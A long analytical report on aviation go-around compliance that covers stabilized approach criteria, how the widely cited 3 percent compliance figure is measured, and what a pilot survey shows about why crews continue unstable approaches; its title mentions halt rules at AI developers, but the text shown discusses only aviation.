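# Why pilots rarely go around after unstable approaches despite no-fault policies, and what this implies for halt rules at AI developers

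## Unstable approaches, go-arounds and the no-fault rule

In an unstable approach, an airliner coming in to land breaks one or more limits on flight path, speed, sink rate, thrust or configuration at or below a set height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet above the airport. Airlines typically require the pilots to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away, and then trying again or diverting to another airport. Many airlines also have a no-fault go-around policy, a written promise not to blame or punish any pilot for going around. Pilots still land from nearly all unstable approaches.

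The limits are called stabilized approach criteria, and the height at which they start to apply is the stable approach height, or gate. Most airlines' criteria closely resemble a list that the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent nonprofit membership body, published in 2000.

### From 1,000 feet to touchdown

Two pilots share the work of an approach. The pilot flying handles the controls, and the pilot monitoring watches the instruments and makes callouts, which are standard spoken reports on the flight. The captain and first officer take turns in these roles, so the pilot monitoring is sometimes the senior pilot.

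Flight Safety Foundation's *Being Prepared to Go Around* (2000) advises crews to talk through a possible go-around at the end of the cruise, covering the gate, the words of the call, who does what, and the route to fly afterwards. During the descent, the aircraft has to lose its cruising height and speed, and air traffic control can make that harder. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Energy Management*, controllers at busy airports commonly ask crews to maintain 160 to 200 knots as far as the outer marker, a radio beacon some miles short of the runway, because this lets them land more aircraft.

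The final approach path usually slopes down at three degrees. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Foundation, use 250 feet per second (about 148 knots) as a round figure for an airliner's speed over the runway. At that speed and slope, an aircraft descends about 13 feet each second. The timings below assume this descent rate, and wind or weight can shift them by several seconds.

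At 1,000 feet the aircraft is about three nautical miles out, and the landing gear should normally be down and the flaps set for landing. In cloud or poor visibility, this is the gate where the approach must meet every criterion. In clear weather the crew has until 500 feet, about 38 seconds later.

The pilot monitoring's callouts at these heights vary between airlines. Under a passive callout procedure, the pilot monitoring speaks only when something is out of limits ("airspeed", for example), so silence can mean either that all is well or that nobody looked. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend active callouts, which the pilot monitoring makes on every approach. Their examples are "configured" or "not configured" at 1,000 feet and "stabilized" or "not stabilized" at 500 feet, with a reply from the pilot flying each time.

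From 500 feet, the aircraft takes about 34 seconds to reach the runway threshold, which it should cross at a height of 50 feet. The pilot flying then raises the nose to slow the descent (the flare), and the wheels normally touch down four to eight seconds later, 1,000 to 2,000 feet along the runway. The aircraft then slows using its brakes, spoilers (panels that rise from the wing and reduce its lift) and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forward.

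The descent from 1,000 feet to touchdown takes a little under 80 seconds. A crew outside the limits at 500 feet has about 40 seconds before touchdown to notice the problem, talk about it and act.

### What counts as stable

*Stabilized Approach*, a Flight Safety Foundation briefing note for airlines, lists in full the elements the Foundation recommended in 2000. *Flying Stabilized Approaches*, revised in October 2006, is the counterpart from the aircraft manufacturer Airbus. *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft*, a study by Campbell, Zaal and colleagues from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and San Jose State University, gives the values that airlines typically use.

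The reference speed is the target speed for crossing the runway threshold with landing flaps set. A dot is a mark on the cockpit scale that shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the instrument landing system's two radio beams. The localizer beam marks the runway centerline, and the glideslope beam marks the descent path. Both beams widen with distance from the runway, so a dot represents fewer feet as the aircraft gets closer.

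| Element | Flight Safety Foundation | Airbus | Typical airline, from Campbell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1,000 ft in cloud or poor visibility, 500 ft in clear weather | Same | Same |
| Glideslope | Within one dot | Within one dot | Within one dot |
| Localizer | Within one dot | Within a quarter of a dot | Within half a dot to one dot |
| Speed | Reference speed to 20 knots above it | Reference speed to 15 knots above it | 5 knots below reference speed to 10–20 knots above it |
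| Sink rate | No more than 1,000 ft per minute | Same | Same |
| Configuration | Set for landing | Set for landing | Flaps and gear set, spoilers armed |
| Thrust | Appropriate, and not below the approach minimum | Steady, usually above idle | Above idle and appropriate |
| Checklists and briefings | Complete | Complete | Not listed |

The Foundation's list also requires that the aircraft stay on the path with only small changes of heading and pitch. A crew that expects to exceed a limit for a known reason, such as a steep approach that requires a higher sink rate, has to brief the exception beforehand.

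The sources agree more on the numbers than on what should happen when an aircraft doesn't meet one. The Foundation's text calls for an immediate go-around if the approach is unstable at the gate or becomes unstable below it, though the accompanying note allows momentary deviations. Airbus requires a go-around at the gate "unless the crew estimates that only small corrections are necessary". A later Airbus article, *Prevention of Unstable Approaches*, recommends that airlines promote the height as a hard gate that no crew passes with a criterion unmet, but also allows crews to continue if they judge that small corrections will be enough. Pilots who interpret that exception broadly have considerable discretion to continue.

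### Why excess height and speed matter

An aircraft that arrives high or fast has to lose its extra energy on the runway if it does not lose it in the air. On a three-degree path, an aircraft travels about 190 feet forward for every 10 feet it descends, so one that crosses the threshold 10 feet too high will touch down roughly 190 feet farther along. Blajev and Curtis give a rule of thumb of 200 feet of extra landing distance for each 10 feet of excess height.

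Excess speed increases landing distance in two ways. The wings keep the aircraft airborne after the flare, and each second of floating uses about 250 feet of runway. After touchdown, the brakes have more energy to absorb, since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Blajev and Curtis give the added distance as 300 feet for each 10 knots above reference speed on a dry runway and 500 feet on a wet one.

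So a crew that crosses the threshold 50 feet too high and 20 knots too fast, on a wet runway, should expect to need about 2,000 feet more than planned. Half of that comes from the speed alone, and 20 knots is within the Foundation's limit for a stable approach. (For the threshold itself, Blajev and Curtis propose a tighter limit of 10 knots.)

The accident that follows most directly from an unstable approach is an overrun, in which the aircraft runs off the end of the runway. Running off the side is a veer-off, and both are runway excursions. Airbus describes excess energy on final approach as a major cause of overruns. In simulator trials by Campbell and colleagues, excess speed at the start of the approach affected the touchdown more than any other deviation they tested.

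Being low or slow is dangerous for other reasons. A slow aircraft is closer to losing the lift that keeps it under control, and a low one may reach the ground before it reaches the runway. Most of the low and slow cases the Foundation studied were controlled flight into terrain, in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realizing how low it is.

### The go-around

A go-around begins with a call. The Foundation suggests a loud and clear "go around/flaps", which announces the decision and prompts the other pilot to act. The pilot flying then sets full go-around thrust. Airbus' *Go-around Handling* (2010) describes this as one quick push of the thrust levers to the forward stop, without counting the clicks. Next, the pilot flying raises the nose to about 15 degrees on an A320 to establish a climb. The pilot monitoring brings the flaps in from their landing setting and,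 once the instruments show a climb, retracts the gear.

From there the crew flies the published missed approach, a charted route and altitude that keep the aircraft clear of terrain and other traffic. In bad weather, a pilot who was looking outside for the runway may suddenly have to fly on instruments, so the Foundation wants the other pilot to watch the instruments throughout. When the aircraft is level and the checklists are done, the crew arranges a second approach with air traffic control or diverts.

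A crew can go around from just above the runway, and even after the wheels have touched down, until the pilots activate the thrust reversers. After that, Blajev and Curtis write, "a go-around is no longer an option". By then, reverse thrust is slowing the aircraft, and the crew cannot count on every reverser stowing again in time. The Foundation's reading list for pilots includes an account of a Learjet accident in which the crew tried to go around after activating the reversers.

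Few pilots get much practice at going around outside a simulator. In a survey of nearly 500,000 flights by 12 airlines between 2010 and 2012, Airbus counted one go-around in every 340 approaches for its A320 family and one in 240 for the larger A330 and A340. Those figures cover go-arounds for all reasons, including weather and blocked runways.

### How the rule came about

Flight Safety Foundation set up its Approach-and-landing Accident Reduction Task Force in 1996. The Foundation's *Killers in Aviation* (1998) collects the final reports that the task force's working groups presented in Cape Town in November 1998. The groups drew on 287 fatal approach-and-landing accidents from 1980 to 1996, detailed studies of 76 accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997, and audits of about 3,300 ordinary flights.

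An approach flown too high and fast or too low and slow was a causal factor in 66 percent of the 76 detailed cases. Only 17 percent of the crews began a go-around when conditions called for one. Every crew in the sample had an accident or a serious incident, so the figure is a poor guide to how often pilots go around in ordinary flying, but it did make the missing go-around a subject in its own right. David Learmount, who covered the Cape Town presentation for the aviation press, described the most common primary cause of these accidents as pilots' disregard of rules. That is stronger than the task force's own category, an omitted or inappropriate action by a crew member.

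The briefing notes followed in 2000. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Introduction to ALAR Briefing Notes* (2000), airlines could use them to write operating procedures and build simulator training, but the notes were not meant to supersede company policy or government regulation. The Foundation had no power to impose them, but they spread anyway. A pilot writing for Aviation Week remembers first hearing the term "stabilized approach" in connection with the Foundation's work in 1998, and credits the briefing note on the subject with changing how most pilots fly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, gives the same two heights in its guidance and says airlines' procedures should require a go-around when an approach is not stable. *Stabilized approaches*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes the passage. Most airlines now have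 such a policy, according to Campbell and colleagues.

American regulators were slower to specify when a crew must abandon a landing. In 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 overran the runway at Little Rock after an unstable approach. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, then recommended that the FAA define detailed parameters for a stable approach and detailed criteria for going around. The FAA published targets for the approach but no specific guidance on when to abandon it, and in 2012 the Board closed the recommendation and marked the FAA's response unsatisfactory. This largely left airlines to set the criteria for a go-around in their own manuals.

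The written no-fault promise is meant to remove a different obstacle, pilots' worry that management will question them for going around. One of the 1998 working groups wrote that there was a "stigma" attached to going around, and that pilots would not be as comfortable with the maneuver as with landing until the industry overcame it. A pilot who goes around burns extra fuel, arrives late and may have to explain why to the passengers. A pilot who also expects questions from the chief pilot has another reason to land. Airbus recommends that airlines adopt a no-fault policy and combine it with go-around training in varied situations, so that crews are confident that they can fly the maneuver and that they won't be blamed for it.

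On paper, the crew's task at the gate is simple. The airline has set the limits and the height in advance, with time to think. It has told the pilots what to do if a limit is broken and promised not to hold a go-around against them. Yet only about 3 percent of unstable approaches end in a go-around, by the industry's usual estimate. In 2011 the Flight Safety Foundation launched the project that led to Blajev and Curtis's report. The Foundation says the project was meant to answer the question "Why are we so poor at complying with established go-around ..."

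## How compliance is measured and what the 3 percent figure means

A compliance rate is the number of unstable approaches that ended in a go-around divided by the total number of unstable approaches. Published rates are not all based on the same criteria for which approaches to count.

### Where the figure comes from

Blajev and Curtis estimate that 3.5 to 4 percent of all approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 percent of those to landing, so the compliance rate is 3 to 5 percent. The summary at the front of their report gives only the 3 percent figure, which is the one people repeat. Greg Marshall, a vice president of the Flight Safety Foundation, used it in the press release *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), where he said that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and around 3 percent of those result in a go-around.

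Blajev and Curtis cite three earlier conference papers for both rates: James Burin's review of the year 2011, a 2013 paper by James Klinect on cockpit observations, and a 2011 paper by Robin Pursey on pilot training. The 2017 project did not measure either rate itself. Curtis's slides about the project, *Go Around Decision Making*, break the figures down by the kind of data behind them.

| Data | Approaches that were unstable | Unstable approaches that ended in a go-around |
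|---|---|---|
| Airbus study | 4% | 3% |
| Line operations safety audits | 3.4% | 4% |
| ASIAS, the FAA's data-sharing program | Not given | 3% |

The methods behind these rows have different weaknesses. Airbus and ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing) use flight data monitoring, in which software checks recordings from ordinary flights against set limits. It can cover every flight an airline makes, but recordings of speeds and flap settings don't show whether the crew finished a checklist. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer in the cockpit notes what the pilots do, including their callouts and checklists, but can watch only one flight at a time. The pilots also know they are being watched. If that changes their behavior, it probably makes them follow the rules more closely, so the 4 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

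Klinect's title refers to 20,000 observations from 100 audits. If the audit rates are based on all 20,000, the observers saw about 680 unstable approaches and about 27 go-arounds. With so few go-arounds, the underlying rate could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 6 percent, so the difference between the audits' 4 percent and the others' 3 percent means very little.

Some of the figures are easier to check than others. The three papers appeared in the proceedings of named safety seminars, so a reader can at least trace them. Burin's was a general review of the year and may have repeated someone else's compliance figure, in which case there are fewer measurements than citations. The bibliography lists the Airbus study only as an undated company document by Pursey. The ASIAS figure could come from either of two talks listed there, a 2014 briefing to regional airlines by the research organization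 MITRE or an undated FAA presentation, and Curtis doesn't specify which. Neither his slides nor the 2017 report gives the number of unstable approaches behind any of the three rates, so nobody can recalculate them from these documents.

Compliance figures from observers and flight recorders are nearly the same, which is some reason to trust them. Blajev and Curtis also heard from organizations that track compliance but did not want to be named. Nearly all of them reported rates between 3 and 5 percent and said the rates had long been in that range.

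### What happens in a million approaches

Take 1,000,000 approaches. At the usual rates, 40,000 of them are unstable. Crews go around from 1,200 of those and continue the other 38,800.

Blajev and Curtis put go-arounds for all reasons at 0.29 percent of approaches, or about 2,900 per million. Airbus counted the same rate, one in 340, for its A320 family. On these numbers, unstable approaches account for about 40 percent of go-arounds. The other 1,700 per million approaches have some other cause, such as bad weather or an aircraft still on the runway.

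The overall go-around rate also provides a check on the 3 percent figure that doesn't depend on the original compliance studies. Assuming about 4 percent of approaches are unstable, compliance would be only 7.25 percent even if all 2,900 go-arounds followed unstable approaches. The go-around rate for long-haul flights was higher, at 0.40 percent, but under the same assumption it would allow compliance of at most 10 percent.

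The check works less well for any single airline. According to a 2013 industry conference on go-around safety, airlines usually make one to three go-arounds per 1,000 approaches, though the rate varies widely between them. An airline at the bottom of that range makes 1,000 go-arounds of all kinds per million approaches, fewer than the 1,200 in the example, so it must have either fewer unstable approaches than average or even lower compliance.

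If every crew followed the rule and nothing else changed, all 40,000 unstable approaches would end in go-arounds. Adding the 1,700 go-arounds made for other reasons gives 41,700, or about one approach in 24. That is 14 times as many go-arounds as crews make now.

In some of the 38,800 continued approaches, the crew corrected the aircraft's height or speed before it crossed the runway threshold. An aircraft that is 25 knots too fast at 1,000 feet in cloud has broken the rule, and it counts as a continued unstable approach even if the crew has it back within limits by 700 feet. The usual figure doesn't separate these recoveries from approaches that stayed unstable all the way down. Blajev and Curtis evidently thought the difference mattered, since they recommended that the industry track compliance separately for the approach and the landing.

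The rate also leaves out some crews who did what the rule is meant to encourage. In Blajev and Curtis's flight data, 40 percent of go-arounds began below 500 feet, so most began at or above that height. If a crew in clear weather sees at 700 feet that the approach won't be stable in time and goes around then, it never reaches the 500-foot gate, and its approach doesn't count as unstable in the strict sense. Nobody has said how many of the 2,900 go-arounds were like this, but counting them as successes would raise the rate somewhat above 3 percent.

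### How many limits an aircraft has to break

Most airline policies require a go-around when an approach breaks a single limit, but many of the flight data programs that measure compliance use a higher threshold. Airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their programs reported an approach only when it had broken more than one limit. Some programs give only a low-level alert until an approach breaks three. Under the ASIAS definition, as Blajev and Curtis describe it, an approach is unstable only if it exceeds more than two parameters.

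The most detailed public account of such a definition is *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022), from Data4Safety, a program coordinated by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that pools flight data from airlines. It describes an algorithm with 12 criteria, which its developers tested on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models. An approach counts as unstable if it meets three of the criteria between 1,000 and 500 feet, or one below 500 feet. Most criteria also have a minimum duration. For example, an aircraft has to be more than 20 knots above its reference speed for three seconds, or more than one dot off the glideslope for five seconds.

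The algorithm misses some approaches that break the rule the pilots are flying under. If an aircraft passes 900 feet in cloud, 25 knots above reference speed but otherwise in order, and slows to within limits by 600 feet, the crew should have gone around under the Foundation's criteria. The algorithm does not record the approach, because only one of its criteria was met and three are required. Similarly, an aircraft descending at 1,100 feet per minute at a height of 400 feet exceeds the Foundation's limit of 1,000 feet per minute but is within the algorithm's limit of 1,200.

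Data4Safety's developers chose the higher number because, when they tried a limit of 1,000 feet per minute held for three seconds, the algorithm flagged many approaches that they considered false positives. They wanted a measure that worked across many airlines and aircraft types, and they tell airlines to adjust it to their own fleets. But a crew's manual may have required them to abandon an approach that a data analyst discards as a false positive.

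These choices can change the compliance rate a lot. If the 40,000 unstable approaches behind the 3 percent figure include only those that broke several limits, and another 40,000 broke a single limit and all landed, then compliance with the written rule would be 1,200 go-arounds out of 80,000, or 1.5 percent. The second 40,000 is invented, but programs that ignore the milder cases probably do tend to overstate compliance with the written rule, because crews are presumably more willing to go around when several things are wrong. The 3 percent figure is too high to the extent that it comes from such programs.

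Pilots may infer from the reporting threshold that breaking a single limit matters little. Blajev and Curtis ask why a crew should worry about doing so if management has set its software not to report it. The programs' designers apparently accept that some unstable approaches carry little risk, but the manual still requires a go-around from all of them.

### The airlines that claim nearly full compliance

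A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their compliance rates approach 100 percent. The report doesn't name these airlines, give their data or describe their methods (other airlines have since described how they raised their rates). Such claims need checking against recorded flights, because managers tend to overestimate their own airline's compliance.

The arithmetic from the million approaches limits what the claim could mean. An airline with 4 percent unstable approaches and full compliance would go around on at least 4 percent of its approaches, more than ten times the usual rate. If its go-around rate is closer to normal, say 0.40 percent, then no more than 0.40 percent of its approaches can be unstable. So the airline either goes around unusually often, has very few unstable approaches, or defines "unstable" narrowly. Having very few unstable approaches would be a real achievement,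 arguably a bigger one than getting crews to go around. A narrow definition would only change which approaches are counted as unstable.

### Newer figures

More recent numbers mostly show how often approaches are unstable. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a database called Flight Data Exchange, which ICAO's *Flight Data Exchange (FDX)* describes as a pooled, de-identified collection of events detected by airlines' flight data monitoring. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the database showed around 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 operations each month from January 2018 to March 2020. As air traffic collapsed in the pandemic, the rate rose to around 28 in April 2020 and 37 in May.

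IATA warned the industry about unstable approaches in Operations Notice 002/2020, which the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations reproduced in its safety bulletin *Unstable Approaches during Reduced Operations* (July 15, 2020). The notice listed high airspeed and low engine thrust as the main contributors, as one would expect from aircraft arriving with too much energy. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022) reports that the rate of unstable approaches returned to acceptable levels after the spring and began to rise again in November and December 2020.

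The rate that alarmed IATA in May 2020, 3.7 percent, is about what Blajev and Curtis had called normal three years earlier. IATA's ordinary rate of 1 to 1.5 percent is around a third of theirs. Pilots may have improved in the meantime, and the two sets of airlines surely differ, but a gap that large probably owes something to definitions as well. It matters for compliance because the unstable approaches are the denominator. If the same 1,200 go-arounds came from 12,500 unstable approaches instead of 40,000, compliance would be nearly 10 percent, without any pilot having done anything differently. (A narrower definition would also remove some of the go-arounds, so 10 percent is the most this change could produce.)

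IATA's project team found, among other problems, that there was no accepted definition of a "high risk" unstable approach, and it proposed that the industry develop a standard way to classify them. An airline could then report its compliance for dangerous approaches separately from trivial ones.

An academic study found a far higher go-around rate because of its sample. In *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, Ross and Tomko (2021) searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American crews voluntarily report incidents. They found 444 reports of unstable approaches by airline crews from 2012 to 2016 and drew a random sample of 95 from those that met their requirements. Crews continued to land in more than 63 percent of the sample and went around in just under 37 percent.

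That is about 12 times the usual figure, but the search covered only approaches that a pilot thought worth reporting, and only reports coded as involving human factors. A crew that is slightly fast at the gate and then lands uneventfully has little reason to file a report. So the result doesn't contradict the 3 percent figure, which is meant to describe ordinary flying.

To get a better figure than these, Blajev and Curtis recommended that the industry calculate compliance every year from pooled worldwide flight data and publish the result. They thought the job suited the Foundation and listed an annual global report among its future tasks. IATA's monthly rates provide only half of what such a report would need, because they measure how often approaches are unstable but not how often crews then go around.

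### Could go-arounds prevent 54 percent of accidents?

Blajev and Curtis call the failure to go around "arguably the greatest threat to flight safety today". They base this largely on one calculation. About 65 percent of accidents happen during approach and landing, and a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of those, or 54 percent of all accidents.

It is unclear what the 83 percent refers to. In the summary of their report, Blajev and Curtis give it as the share of runway excursions that a go-around would have avoided, according to a Foundation study covering 16 years of excursions. In the background chapter, they write that more than 80 percent of approach-and-landing accidents were preventable, and cite Burin's 2011 review. Curtis also applies the 83 percent to approach-and-landing accidents in his slides, again citing Burin. The multiplication works only if the figure covers all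 approach-and-landing accidents. Runway excursions were 33 percent of all accidents from 1994 to 2010, and 83 percent of 33 percent is about 27 percent, half the published claim. Burin's paper should settle which reading is right. A study limited to excursions could not by itself show what would have happened in other kinds of accident, such as flying into a hillside.

Either way, "preventable" is a generous word here, because with hindsight a go-around would have avoided almost any landing accident. It is harder to judge whether the crew had a reason to go around while it was still possible. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that all of these studies are somewhat subjective, but are reassured by the similar results.

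In the Foundation's data, 52 percent of landing excursions followed a stable approach, so those crews had no unstable approach to abandon. The problem arose only during the landing itself. The share was 66 percent for veer-offs and 37 percent for overruns. (The share of veer-offs that followed an unstable approach is 37 percent in the report and 44 percent in the slides. Neither adds up to 100 with the 66 percent figure, but the 52 percent total is consistent with that figure.) Boeing found that 68 percent of overruns between 2003 and 2010 followed stable approaches, almost the reverse of the Foundation's result for overruns. The two studies covered different accidents and may also have used different definitions of a stable approach.

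Perfect compliance at the gate would not have prevented an excursion that followed a stable approach. The 54 percent therefore assumes that crews also go around when a good approach turns into a bad landing, for instance when the aircraft floats far down the runway. Blajev and Curtis recommend callouts that continue into the landing because they want crews to do this. But the 3 percent compliance rate covers only the decision to go around after an unstable approach, so it doesn't show how often crews make the right decision during the landing.

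Accident databases offer another way to estimate how much the gate rule could achieve, because they record whether an unstable approach contributed to each accident. IATA found that unstable approaches contributed to 14 percent of accidents from 2011 to 2020. *Unstable Approaches*, a guide by the air traffic control providers' trade body CANSO, produced with IATA and the pilots' and controllers' federations, covers 2012 to 2016. About 61 percent of accidents in that period happened during approach and landing, and unstable approaches were a factor in 16 percent of those, or about 10 percent of all accidents.

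| What the estimate covers | Calculation | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Approach-and-landing accidents that a go-around at any point could have avoided | 65% × 83% | 54% |
| Runway excursions that a go-around at any point could have avoided | 33% × 83% | 27% |
| Runway excursions after an unstable approach | 33% × 48% | 16% |
| Accidents with an unstable approach as a factor, 2011–2020 (IATA) | Direct count | 14% |
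| Approach-and-landing accidents with an unstable approach as a factor, 2012–2016 (CANSO) | 61% × 16% | 10% |

The 16 percent for excursions is rough because it counts every excursion as a landing excursion and leaves out other kinds of accident. The last two rows depend on what investigators found and recorded. The share varies from year to year. IATA gives 26 percent of approach-and-landing accidents for 2016 to 2020, well above the 16 percent for the earlier period, and 29 percent of all accidents in 2020 alone, though that was only ten accidents.

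The estimates limited to unstable approaches range from 10 to 16 percent, far below 54. The larger claim has still been widely repeated. Ross and Tomko narrow it further, writing that crews could have avoided 83 percent of approach-and-landing accidents by going around from their unstable approaches. That is hard to believe, because about half of the landing excursions in the Foundation's own data followed stable approaches.

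For 2016 to 2020, IATA also counted accidents in which the crew failed to go around after an approach became unstable. These made up 14 of 70 runway and taxiway excursions and 9 of 28 hard landings. IATA writes that 33 percent of excursions involved unstable approaches, but its table shows 14 of 70 for these too, which is 20 percent. The 33 percent appears to be the share of unstable-approach accidents that were excursions.

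## What pilots report about continuing or going around

Flight recorders can show that a crew landed from an unstable approach, but not what the pilots were thinking. To find out, the Flight Safety Foundation commissioned a worldwide survey from the Presage Group, a firm that analyzes employee behavior for aviation and other industries. The survey is directly relevant to no-fault policies because pilots reported what they expected from their airlines if they went around.

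### How the survey worked

Presage ran the survey online between February and September 2012 (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013, *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?*). It recruited pilots through safety staff at airlines and pilots' associations and through social media. It promised them anonymity, and 2,340 pilots completed the survey. Blajev and Curtis put participation at 34 percent, apparently of those who visited the survey's website. Two-thirds of the respondents were captains, and the median pilot had 10,000 flight hours.

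Each pilot described one unstable approach from the past five years, either the most recent they had continued to landing or the most recent that had ended in a go-around. The questions covered the minutes before the decision, including which limits the aircraft had broken, what the weather was like, what the crew discussed and how risky the situation seemed. The pilots then judged the decision in hindsight.

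Pilots who had only gone around in those five years (27 percent of the sample) described a go-around, and pilots who had only landed (21 percent) described a landing. The rest had done both, and Presage assigned them at random to describe either a go-around (16 percent of the sample, or roughly 370 pilots) or a landing (36 percent, or roughly 840).

The random assignment was meant to separate the effects of the situation from those of the pilot. A pilot who has only gone around may be more cautious than one who has only landed, or may work for a stricter airline. The pilots in the two assigned groups had all done both, so differences in their answers should come from the events they described. The comparisons below are between these two groups unless otherwise stated.

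### How risky the approach seemed

| Pilots' ratings | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Gut feeling for threats (1–6) | 4.30 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Ability to anticipate a go-around (1–6) | 4.11 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Confidence in flying a go-around (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34 | No |
| Expected company support for a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
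| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 | Yes |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 | No |
| We made the right decision (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 | Yes |
| We should not have made that decision (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 | Yes |

Pilots who landed remembered the approach as much less dangerous than pilots who went around did. The gap was 1.84 points, more than a third of the scale's full range. Both groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around and reported similar levels of fatigue, so neither doubts about their own skill nor fatigue explains the difference.

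The survey also asked pilots to rate, on a four-point scale, how strongly various factors had influenced their decision. Pilots who went around rated the aircraft's instabilities highest, at 2.98. Pilots who landed rated their own experience highest, at 2.68, followed by the crew's competency, and rated the instabilities only 1.57. They recalled landing because they trusted themselves to manage the problem.

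Most of the pilots who landed knew there was a problem. Seventy-one percent said they had actively considered or discussed excess speed, and 62 percent said the same of an excessive sink rate, compared with 83 and 73 percent of those who went around. Of those who landed, 46 percent said the crew had discussed going around. The survey provides little information about crews who never noticed that the approach was unstable, because they would have no event to recall.

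### The other pilot

Across the whole sample, 56 percent of pilots who described a go-around recalled someone prompting the crew to make one. Among those who described a landing, 13 percent recalled such a prompt, which the crew apparently didn't act on. Part of this difference is to be expected, since somebody has to propose a go-around before the crew flies one.

If we assume, generously, that the pilots' accounts are typical of ordinary flying, we can combine these percentages with the usual compliance rate. Of 1,000 unstable approaches, 30 would end in a go-around, about 17 of them after someone suggested it. Of the 970 landings, about 126 would also follow such a prompt. A prompt would then raise the chance of a go-around from about 1.5 percent to 12 percent, but crews would still land seven times out of eight after one.

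Smith and colleagues also found that pilots who landed felt more pressure from the other pilot to continue and expected less support for a go-around than those who went around. They were less comfortable challenging a colleague or being challenged, and they worried more about losing face. First officers more often described landings, which Smith and colleagues link to their reluctance to take authority from the captain.

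The differences behind this account are small. On Presage's overall measure of how well the crew kept each other safe, the two assigned groups scored 4.49 and 4.24 out of 6. Their general willingness to challenge a colleague was almost identical, and the difference in the proportion of first officers was not significant. Pilots who landed gave reliably higher ratings for peer and commercial pressure, but both ratings stayed below 2 on a scale that starts at 1. If those ratings are right, pressure pushed some crews toward landing but was not the main reason for most landings.

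Pilots who had only gone around in the past five years reported the most pressure from passengers to land, with a score of 4.26 out of 6. This fits poorly with any simple account in which pressure makes pilots continue, but none of the differences on this question was significant.

### What pilots expected from their airlines

Only 3 to 7 percent of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimands pilots for go-arounds. The figure was 4 percent in both groups that described a landing. Even if all of those pilots landed because they feared a reprimand, the other 96 percent must have had some other reason.

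Pilots in both assigned groups also expected strong support for a go-around, at about 5 out of 6. The difference between the groups was 0.11 points and not significant. In their 2013 article, Smith and colleagues write that pilots who landed had anticipated less support at the time, but this is true only when the comparison includes pilots who had no choice of which event to describe. The highest score, 5.25, came from pilots who had only gone around, and they may work for more supportive airlines.

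Fear of punishment therefore explains little of the difference between landing and going around in this sample. No-fault policies may still have worked in the narrow sense that pilots believe them, which removed one reason to land while crews kept landing for other reasons. The results don't show that an airline could drop its policy without harm, because the published pilot results don't compare airlines with and without one. A reprimand is also fairly formal, so a pilot who answered "no" to that question might still expect an awkward phone call from the chief pilot.

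The recruitment may also have biased the sample. Airlines whose safety staff pass on a survey about go-arounds probably take the subject seriously, so pilots at more punitive airlines may be missing. A lot of pilots would have to be missing to turn 4 percent into a major cause, but the true figure could well be higher.

Pilots were less sure that their airlines enforced the rule against landing. Between 43 and 50 percent said their company reprimands pilots for continuing an unstable approach. The share was 50 percent among pilots assigned to recall a go-around and 45 percent among those assigned to recall a landing, and the difference was again not significant. So expecting punishment for landing doesn't distinguish the groups any better than expecting punishment for going around.

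Pilots who went around mostly agreed that their company had supported the decision (5.17 out of 6). Pilots who landed mostly disagreed both that their company had supported them (2.18) and that it had criticized them (2.22). Many airlines seem not to have reacted to these landings, perhaps because nobody in management knew about them.

### Second thoughts about landing

Pilots who continued generally landed uneventfully. On average, they rated "our landing was normal" 4.74 out of 6 and "we had a hard/rough landing" 1.55. Even so, many were unhappy with their decision to continue. They leaned toward agreeing that they should not have continued, and they rated having made the right decision 3.51, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Pilots who went around had hardly any regrets.

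Of the pilots assigned to recall a landing, 43 percent said the event had changed their views on calling go-arounds, about twice the share among those assigned to recall a go-around. Their answers don't show whether they became stricter. A pilot who lands and later regrets it has already broken the rule, and Blajev and Curtis doubt that pilots foresee the regret early enough for it to affect their decision.

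Blajev and Curtis see a conflict between this regret and what they describe as the same pilots' belief that company criteria for going around are unrealistic. They suggest that the belief is partly a rationalization, one that makes the next unstable landing easier to justify. But the survey hardly shows such a belief. Agreement with company policy was 4.24 among pilots assigned to recall a landing and 4.29 among those assigned a go-around, both on the positive side of the scale. (A separate exercise in the survey, which asked at what heights and deviations pilots would personally go around, is better evidence of disagreement with the criteria.)

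### The nine kinds of awareness

Presage explains all this with a model that divides a pilot's awareness of the situation into nine parts. Its researchers wrote in AeroSafety World, the Foundation's magazine, that they had already applied the model in several other settings. The scores below are out of 6 and again come from the two assigned groups.

| Kind of awareness | What it covers | Recalled a go-around | Recalled a landing |
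|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | Gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 |
| Functional | Reading the instruments | 4.36 | 3.28 |
| Critical | Using past experience to judge what is normal | 4.28 | 3.90 |
| Anticipatory | Seeing threats as they develop | 3.74 | 3.37 |
| Task-empirical | Knowing the aircraft's limits | 4.72 | 4.77 |
| Compensatory | Knowing how and when to correct | 3.28 | 2.43 |
| Relational | Using the crew to stay safe | 4.49 | 4.24 |
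| Hierarchical | Knowing the procedures | 4.42 | 4.19 |
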